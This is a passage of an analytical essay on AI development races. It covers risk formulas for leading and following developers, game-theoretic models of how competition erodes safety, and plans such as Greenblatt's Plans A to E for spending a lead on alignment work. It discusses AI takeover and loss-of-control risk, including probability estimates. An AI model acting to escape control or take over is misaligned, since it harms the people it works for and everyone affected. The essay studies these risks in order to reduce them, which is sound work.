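The formula also shows that the pull on followers can determine whether a delay by the leader raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose the leader waits three months and uses the time to reduce p_L from 10% to 8%, while p_F stays at 40%. If the follower carries on as before (k = 0), the lead drops from six months to three, q rises to about 0.71, and the total risk rises from 28% to 34%. If the follower depends entirely on copying (k = 1), it also arrives three months later, q stays at 0.5, and the total risk falls to 26.4%.

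### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two developers' failures as independent, although they would probably tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the failures overlap as much as possible. At q = 0.5, the leader causes a catastrophe in 10% of cases and the follower would cause one in 20%, including all the cases where the leader does, so the total risk is 20% instead of 28%. Halving p_L does not reduce this total, because the follower would fail in those cases anyway, while halving p_F reduces it by 10 points. At q = 0.1 the result is reversed, and halving p_L reduces the total by 5 points while halving p_F does not reduce it. Overlapping failures therefore make the choice between halving p_L and halving p_F more important without changing which is better.

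Extra followers can change the answer. With five followers, each with a p_F of 40% and a q of 0.1, the total risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.96⁵ ≈ 27%.

Halving p_L would lower the risk by about 4 points, while halving p_F for all five followers would lower it by about 8. Even if each follower is contained 90% of the time, followers together can pose a greater risk than the leader if there are enough of them.

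The formula also assigns each developer a single probability of catastrophe. Because the leader faces this risk more than once, p_L has to cover everything it builds for as long as the danger lasts, including systems much stronger than its first. p_L and q are also linked, since a leader that rushed to use its AI against rivals, for example in a pivotal act, might reduce q but increase p_L.

### Should a careful developer try to lead?

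If the leader's caution matters so much, perhaps careful people should try to lead. Anthropic's founders gave roughly this reason for building a technology that worried them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

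Anthropic originally put more weight on research. It argued in 2023 that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need large models to learn how those methods change with scale, and to produce convincing evidence if such systems turn out to be very dangerous. These are good reasons to have access to models near the frontier, but not to be first. In 2022 Anthropic itself did safety research on a model it had chosen not to release. By November 2026 it had released the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

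Amodei has another argument for being in front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A successful company can show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on others to adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is his own account, but at least one example is public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

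Companies can copy a safety promise more easily than a safety practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment to give evaluators full access excellent but says the companies have not kept it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks the practices at Anthropic's "top" are still badly inadequate, so getting everyone to adopt them wouldn't be enough.

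The most important reply is that a careful developer speeds everyone up by joining the race. Amodei accepts that a company in first place has more influence over the others but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi argues that Anthropic's attempt to reach superintelligence encourages others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less powerfully than from first place. The main question is how much influence a company gains by moving from second to first, compared with how much it speeds up its rivals, and neither of them gives a number for this.

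The formula gives a rough idea of what a careful developer has to achieve. Suppose there are two careless developers, each with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and q is 0.5 for whichever comes second. The total risk is 52%. Now a careful developer with a 10% chance joins and gets there first. Both careless developers are still there, but now as followers, and the total risk is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 42%.

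Joining lowers the total risk by almost 10 percentage points if it changes nothing else. But the benefit disappears if the extra competition raises all three developers' chances of causing a catastrophe by about 30%, to 13% and 52%. The new developer also has to be much more careful than the others. If its own chance of causing a catastrophe were above 25%, joining would increase the total risk even if nobody sped up, because it adds one more system that could go wrong. A careful leader could justify a chance above 25% if its AI also helped to contain the followers, which would reduce q.

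The incidents of 2026 make it hard to be confident that any leading company is that much safer than its rivals. Nobody can cleanly measure how much Anthropic has accelerated the others, either. OpenAI and Google were already competing, and OpenAI, not Anthropic, announced o1. But Anthropic is now a major participant, and its effect on the race can't be ignored. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company asking the industry to slow down is winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Figures like that encourage investors to fund its competitors too. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because Karpf thinks unregulated competition among a few companies for customers and investment will produce the worst outcomes whatever their leaders believe.

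A careful developer must also be able to act on what it learns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the AI's capabilities stay below the level the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests to detect when a system is approaching that level. These tests are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Racing to be first can therefore undermine the research that justified being near the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Zvi says Amodei hasn't explained why he expects to find out in time.

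Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he makes a similar argument about countries when he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Rendall and colleagues reply that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and might start if it becomes convinced there is a race. The calculated bet assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless of what the careful developer does. If a leader's progress speeds up its followers, that assumption is partly wrong, and the developer has to count some of the followers' risk as its own.

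## How does competition change the care each developer takes?

A developer with a rival close behind may skip tests it would otherwise have run, so the chance that its first superintelligence causes a catastrophe depends partly on its lead. The risk formula in the previous section left this out by treating each developer's chance as a separate number. Since 2013, researchers have studied this effect with game theory, in which each player does what serves it best given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only its own. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, so the models can't predict how careful a real company will be, but they do show what makes caution a bigger or smaller disadvantage.

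### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins.
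4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit on ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, the teams have similar abilities, and one can easily overtake another by dropping a few precautions.

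Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by a capability gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team undercuts the leader if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets s at Δ/e, capped at 1. It always wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

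If the gap is 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without being undercut, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the second team, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win, so the second team would undercut the leader.

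In this model, the leader's care is proportional to its lead over the second team, and if the two are level, the winner takes no precautions. The second team can make superintelligence more dangerous without building it, because its presence can reduce the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.3. So even someone who worries only about the leader's system has a reason to want the second team further behind.

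We can convert the gap into months if we know how long the precautions take. If taking every precaution delays a team by 12 months compared with taking none, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and with e = 1 the leader can take half of the full precautions. If full precautions took 36 months, the same lead would allow only a sixth of them. Halving the time that precautions take helps as much as doubling the lead.

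### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost are equal when

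s = µ/(e·n),

and teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take fewer precautions than strong ones. With two teams and e = 1, for example, a team of capability x chooses s = x/2, up to a maximum of 1.

The table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in four races.

| Teams | Enmity e | Limit µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
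|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. The first row shows why most clearly. Two teams that know nothing take full precautions, because cutting a few would only slightly improve their odds of winning. Learning the gap between them can then only reduce safety. If the gap is 1.2, the leader keeps the full precautions it was already taking, but if it is 0.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3.

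Learning about rivals is less clearly harmful for teams that already know their own capability. In the third row, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when each team also learns the other's capability. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts corners in case the race is close, though it might not need to.

Luck also affects the value of information. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this rule with one that gives the weaker side a chance. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

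e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1, and a chance of over 99% if m is 20.

With this change, a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless m is high. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the corner-cutting by states that discover they are close. When m is high, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and close races become dangerous enough to reverse the result.

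Superintelligence could fall on either side of that line. Research is uncertain, which suggests a low m. But if the first developer to automate its research pulls far ahead, as in some accounts of an intelligence explosion, even a small lead could be decisive. The effect of publishing exact capability gaps would then depend on whether a small lead is decisive, which people disagree about.

### More developers, and a bigger prize for speed

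Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case in the table above. In the 2013 model, adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters a lot and each team knows just its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that version, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

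*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

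An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 5 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. A firm on its own wouldn't build AGI, because it would expect 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. If a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −1.5. Joining and winning half the time is worth 0.35 − 1.5 = −1.15, so the firm joins. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some company leaders warn about AI, invest billions in it and ask for regulation at the same time.

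In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Richer firms are less likely to cause a catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can pay for more safety as well as more speed, but more likely to cause one when there are more. Meta's billions could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many other serious competitors it has.

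In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. The paper models three identical companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with an AI that can automate AI engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, but each company wants to finish early and win a commercial prize.

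A company will delay by another month if this reduces the total hazard by enough. Let r be the monthly discount rate, N the number of companies, π the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain, and κ how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. The hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay is

r, if one rule binds every company, and

N·r + κ(N − 1)π, if each decides for itself.

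The first term of the second expression is rN because each company counts only the risk that its own speed adds, one Nth of the total. The second term accounts for the prize a company takes from someone else by arriving early. With Gan's numbers (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5), the required reduction is 0.25% a month under a common rule and about 8.3% a month for a competing company.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
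|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two companies competing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies competing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies competing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The figures for three competing companies are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend 50% on research. The other rows depend on those choices, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies choose 50%.

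Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that more safety research would reduce the risk as much as people expect. In the model, safer technology makes speed less dangerous, so companies go faster. Safety normally gets 5% of each company's computing. If every company had to devote 25% to safety, the competing companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under a common rule.

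If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's system. In Gan's model, the companies then slow down to the pace of the common rule. This is nearly the opposite of the worry that open models help reckless followers, because Gan keeps the list of companies fixed and leaves out foreign rivals. In practice, companies also publish late and keep some findings private, which would restore part of the reward for speed.

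### When developers can respond to each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their speed at any moment to any value from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

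Suppose this hazard is a constant λ a year. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, profits grow by α − β a year. If both go at the speed of safety, profits grow by g(α − β) and there is no risk. Both firms do better by going at that speed if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

But suppose that one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing down, the leader loses (1 − g)α of growth and avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing down pays only if

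λ > (1 − g)α,

which is a higher bar.

Between the two values, racing and going at the speed of safety are both stable outcomes. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. The firms can't sustain a safe pace below the range, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium above it. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes it easier for self-interested firms to go slowly. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies respond to more safety by speeding up, because they compete for a prize that depends on arrival dates and can't punish a rival for breaking an informal agreement.

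In the safe equilibrium, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. A leader that is too far above the safe level keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader facing a determined racer gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only 1.5%, so a little concern for the rest of society might change the leader's decision. But the model doesn't limit how dangerous a race can be for people who don't own the firms, and a stable race can still be terrible for them.

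Secrecy makes the safe equilibrium harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible only after L years. A firm that secretly races then gains a lead of L(1 − g) in capability before its rival can respond. In the middle range of hazards, the firms can maintain a safe pace only if L is short enough. With r = 3, the values of α, β and g above, and a constant hazard of 0.9, the maximum delay is about seven months. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only one month. Two firms can therefore tolerate more secrecy when they have more to fear from racing, though these rates are not realistic.

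Outside evaluators who see internal AI models could shorten the delay, but only if they can publish what they find, which METR couldn't fully do at Anthropic. Keeping a rival ignorant of the gap might reduce the risk in the 2013 model, but it makes a mutual slowdown less likely in this one.

Each firm also has to believe that the other is rational. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that want this but aren't sure whether their rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In their model, stopping is always best for both firms. If each firm has little trust in the other's rationality, both race until disaster arrives, even if both are rational. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust,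 two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Even here, at moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can make both firms keep racing. If each firm can quickly see that the other has stopped, it can wait for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough.

### When both the leader and the follower prefer to stop

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or to pause for maximum safety. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure the researchers take from their reading of expert surveys. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a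 loss of control is worth −C, where C can be much more than 1.

The two states' choices depend on the capability gap, how uncertain the result is, and C. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with fairly little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Capability gap | Both race | Intermediate outcome | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: each pauses only if the other does | C above 8.9 |
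| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races | C above 3.6 |

Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning more than the frontrunner's, because the laggard would otherwise lose more often. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause and a 38% chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. People fear this situation when they warn that a careful leader will only hand victory to a careless follower. In the model, it occurs only for a limited range of C, which measures how bad a loss of control is relative to how good a safe win is. If C is above 3.6, the laggard would rather pause too.

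Human extinction would presumably be a far greater loss to a state than that. But governments act on the loss they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates world politics. They cite surveys, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived loss is growing. Much of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and worry among researchers and voters is only an indirect measure of what a government would give up.

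When the winner's advantage is smaller, coming second is less bad, so a lower C is enough for both states to pause. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect, because a state that isn't sure a sprint would win has less reason to take the risk. With two equal states, doubling σ reduces the C at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to about 0.8.

### Where the models disagree

In these models, a larger reward for being first makes developers less careful. In most of them, more competitors also increase the total risk, although Gan finds that individual companies can slow down when each extra company adds its own hazard. The main differences between the models' results come from three assumptions.

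| Model | Whose system can cause the disaster | Can players respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner's, or both sides' in one version | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | The winner's | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The more advanced firm's | Yes |
| Gan | Every company's | No, each sets one constant pace |

Whether teams can respond to each other explains the main conflict over information. If they choose only once, a team can use knowledge of a small gap to undercut its rival, but not to reward restraint. If they choose repeatedly, each can slow down on condition that the other does too, which requires seeing what the other is doing. Real developers make both kinds of choice. A company can slow its research for a month and watch how its rivals respond, but it can't take back the release of a dangerous system.

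The kind of information developers have about each other also matters. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals how far ahead the company is. This might keep most of the benefit of transparency and avoid some of the harm. It would be hard in practice, since a company's pace is a clue to its lead.

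The models also differ on how rivals respond if one company shows restraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down if a firm makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model, when all companies are nearly level, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a company has without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so a small act of restraint doesn't change rivals' speed. A larger one makes them slow down, but by less than the company showing restraint.

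The most important assumption for comparing the leader's date with the follower's is whose system is dangerous. In the 2013 model and in Roussel and colleagues', the race ends when somebody wins, so a follower can't cause a disaster after the leader has succeeded. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm adds no danger while it is behind. A follower affects the risk in these models only by changing what the leader does. The models can't show that the leader's date matters more, because they leave out the risk from a careless follower that arrives six months later.

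Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to including such a follower. In one version of their model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows, because safety then benefits everyone and each state has a reason to leave it to the other. But none of the models here includes a leader that succeeds safely and a follower that arrives several months later with its own risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

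### Racing against a rival who isn't there

Developers respond to the gap they think exists, which may not be the true one. Suppose the true gap in the 2013 model is 0.6 and e = 1. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it wrongly believes the gap is 0.3, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. It would have won at either safety level, so the extra risk gained it nothing.

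Underestimating the rival has a different effect. If the true gap is 0.3 but the leader believes it is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. A second team that notices can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster just over 70%, almost the same as if the leader had known the true gap. In this model, underestimating a rival therefore mainly changes who wins. A leader that wants above all to win will tend to avoid that mistake by assuming its rival is close, even though overestimating a rival is more dangerous for everyone else.

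The best-known historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared that Germany would get there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the German project would fail. During the American project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team found ignition improbable and went ahead, although some members were still worried until after the first test. The United States might have built the bomb without the German threat, but the threat made it harder to argue for waiting.

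AI companies could easily make a similar mistake. In 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from 1.2 to 11 months, depending on the method. If full precautions take 12 months and e = 1, a leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 if it believes the lower figure and about 0.9 if it believes the higher one. A benchmark that makes a follower look closer than it is could therefore do harm, even if nobody intended it to.

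A mistaken belief that a rival will race can also become true. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when hazards are in the middle range, the best reply to a rival that always races is to race too. A company that wrongly believes its rival always races will therefore race, and the rival may then have to do the same. Rendall and colleagues worry that this could happen between countries if American talk of a race persuades China to start one.

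### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys of AI experts, thinks people confuse whether developers are racing with whether racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares this to a group of chess champions who play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The event isn't a chess tournament just because they are playing chess. She suggests thinking of AI developers as rival cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before the others do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing another city pull one in isn't a good reason to do the same.

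The distinction matters because people use the race to justify going fast at other people's expense, and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if going fast is the best selfish strategy. In her 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace points out that one side can at least win a normal arms race, whereas here an advanced AI could itself be the winner. She instead compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would.

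The 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the argument that "if we don't build it, they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states face this dilemma only if C is below 1.6. From 1.6 to 8.9, racing is best only if the other side races, so the states have a problem of trust. Above 8.9, racing is a mistake whatever the other side does. Grace's objection is strongest in that last range, but it also has some force in the middle one, where a credible agreement would be enough to stop both sides.

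An article in Lawfare makes a different objection, that the word "race" makes most people imagine a finish line. According to the article, American superiority in AI may bring some marginal benefits, but the metaphor makes these seem absolutely necessary and makes every policy look like a sprint that only one country can win. This is a good criticism of how people talk about ordinary AI progress, where a country can be a few months behind and still benefit. It is less convincing for superintelligence if the first developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would be much like a finish line.

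The word "race" also fits companies better than it fits countries or the public. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors who would become rich or famous. In Gan's model, the companies compete for a commercial prize, and if the reward for arriving early is large enough, they go much faster than they would if they set their pace together. They are racing even if everyone else would be better off if they went slower.

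## Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

A leader spends its lead when it slows capability work to do safety work while still ahead of the nearest follower. Some writers call this "burning the lead". The extra time may lower p_L, the chance that the leader's own system causes a catastrophe. But each month of delay moves the leader's arrival date, T_L, a month closer to the follower's, T_F, unless the follower slows down too. That leaves less time between the two arrivals to prepare for the follower's system.

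### What a delay has to achieve

The risk formula from the discussion of the leader's date covers both effects:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p_L)(1 − q·p_F).

As before, p_F is the risk from a follower if nobody stops it, and q is the chance that nobody does. With the same invented numbers (p_L = 10%, p_F = 40% and q = 0.5), the total risk is 28%.

Suppose the leader halts and uses the time to cut p_L to 5%. If q stays at 0.5, the total risk falls to 24%. If q rises to 0.7 because less time remains to prepare for the follower, the total rises to 31.6%. At q = 0.7, the risk from the follower alone is 28%, so the halt couldn't have lowered the total even if it had made the leader's system perfectly safe.

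The next table uses the earlier illustration in which every six months of lead halves q. It starts from a six-month lead and shows the value of p_L that keeps the total risk at 28%.

| Length of halt | Lead left | q | Break-even p_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 month | 5 months | 0.56 | 7.2% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 0.63 | 3.7% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.71 | Impossible |

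The first month of a halt has to remove more than a quarter of the leader's risk, and the second has to remove almost half of what is left. A more dangerous leader gains more from halting. If the leader's risk, p_L, starts at 40%, the total risk is 52%, and a three-month halt that halves p_L reduces the total to about 43%. But the developers most willing to halt are probably the careful ones, which gain the least from it.

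The leader can improve these odds by sharing what it learns. Suppose a three-month halt cuts p_L to 5% and produces safety methods that lower p_F from 40% to 30% once the follower adopts them. The total risk is then about 25%, even though the lead has shrunk to three months.

The table also assumes that the follower keeps advancing at the same speed while the leader waits. A follower that depends on copying the leader will slow down too.

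### How long could a halted leader stay ahead?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a follower takes to reach the level at which a leader has stopped. The follower in the model makes progress through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month, so the follower's total speed is a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to copy. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

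ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months,

where G is the gap on the day of the halt.

Let s be the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader at that moment. For a follower that had been keeping pace, the formula then simplifies to

catch-up time = lead × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s.

If the leader halts, a follower that copies nothing takes as long as the lead to catch up. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from the leader takes twice as long, so a six-month lead would allow a halt of about 12 months.

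The full model covers the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's model of competing companies, with computing power doubling every six months and better AI speeding up research. The table shows how long a follower that starts six months behind takes to catch up.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
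| None | 6.0 |
| None, and as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |

The first row is Gan's main case. Its 12 months are an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated that the follower must get 81% of its progress from the leader for that example to hold. A small laboratory that relies on distillation might be close to the first row, while a company like Google, with its own researchers and about as much computing power as the leader, is probably closer to the last. Such a company would catch up in less than six months because it would have more computing power to make the same advances than the leader had when it made them.

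A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the main case, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, so a leader that keeps its research at least that fast stays in first place. Because research in the model has diminishing returns, that speed takes 0.86% of the leader's computing power instead of the usual 50%. The follower still gets closer, so any later halt would have to be shorter.

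In the main case, a leader can even stop for three years and still reach superintelligence first. The follower passes the leader's frozen level during the halt, but then has nobody to copy and progresses very slowly. The leader restarts and finishes in month 39.6. A laboratory that can only imitate might slow down like this, but it isn't believable that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would do so when following one another.

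Gan also estimates the effect on risk, using numbers meant only as an illustration. The chance of catastrophe is 80% when both sides race, but 29% if the leader halts for 12 months at the start and puts the freed computing power into safety research. These figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both sides, for example by using its AI for defence. If both sides pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if the follower goes on to build its own system.

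The timing of the delay matters too. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the leader has no rival, but raises the total chance from 80% to 97% when a rival is racing. The risk rises in the race because most of the delay comes late, when both systems are already very capable, and the rival catches up at the most dangerous stage. A leader in this model should therefore use its lead early in the takeoff.

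A leader can also gain time with better security. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra months for a longer halt, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%.

### Plans for spending a lead

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks possible responses to advanced AI by how much political will they require. It also includes a fifth, Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) uses similar letters and adds a Plan S.

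| Plan | Greenblatt's version | Version in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about 10 years of safety work | The United States and China agree to slow down |
| B | The US government secures a lead of 1 to 3 years | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of 2 to 9 months | The United States pauses alone for a few months |
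| D | A small team inside the company does what it can with little computing power | Companies race to superintelligence |
| E | Almost nobody works on the problem | None |
| S | None | Governments shut down development |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements. The difference between two plans reflects both the extra time and the larger number of people who want to use it well, so it doesn't measure the value of the time alone. Although Plan A has the lowest risk, Greenblatt thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D.

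Plan C is the one in which a company uses its lead for safety. The company would do alignment work quickly, then hand further research over to AI systems it trusts enough to continue it. Greenblatt expects this handover to be rushed and "janky". A lead of 2 to 9 months is somewhat optimistic, since the lags measured in 2026 were mostly 1 to 7 months.

In the *AI 2040* version, the American government sees by 2030 that AI is about to take over AI research completely, and it presses for a pause of a few months. It has no verified deal with China and does nothing to slow China down, so the pause can last only as long as the American lead.

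*AI 2040* favors Plan A. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report that its authors consider every alternative worse, even though they give Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A does happen. He had already warned against something close to Plan C, an ending of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the leading American developer pauses at the last minute, solves alignment and survives. In an interview with Rodriguez, he called this a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

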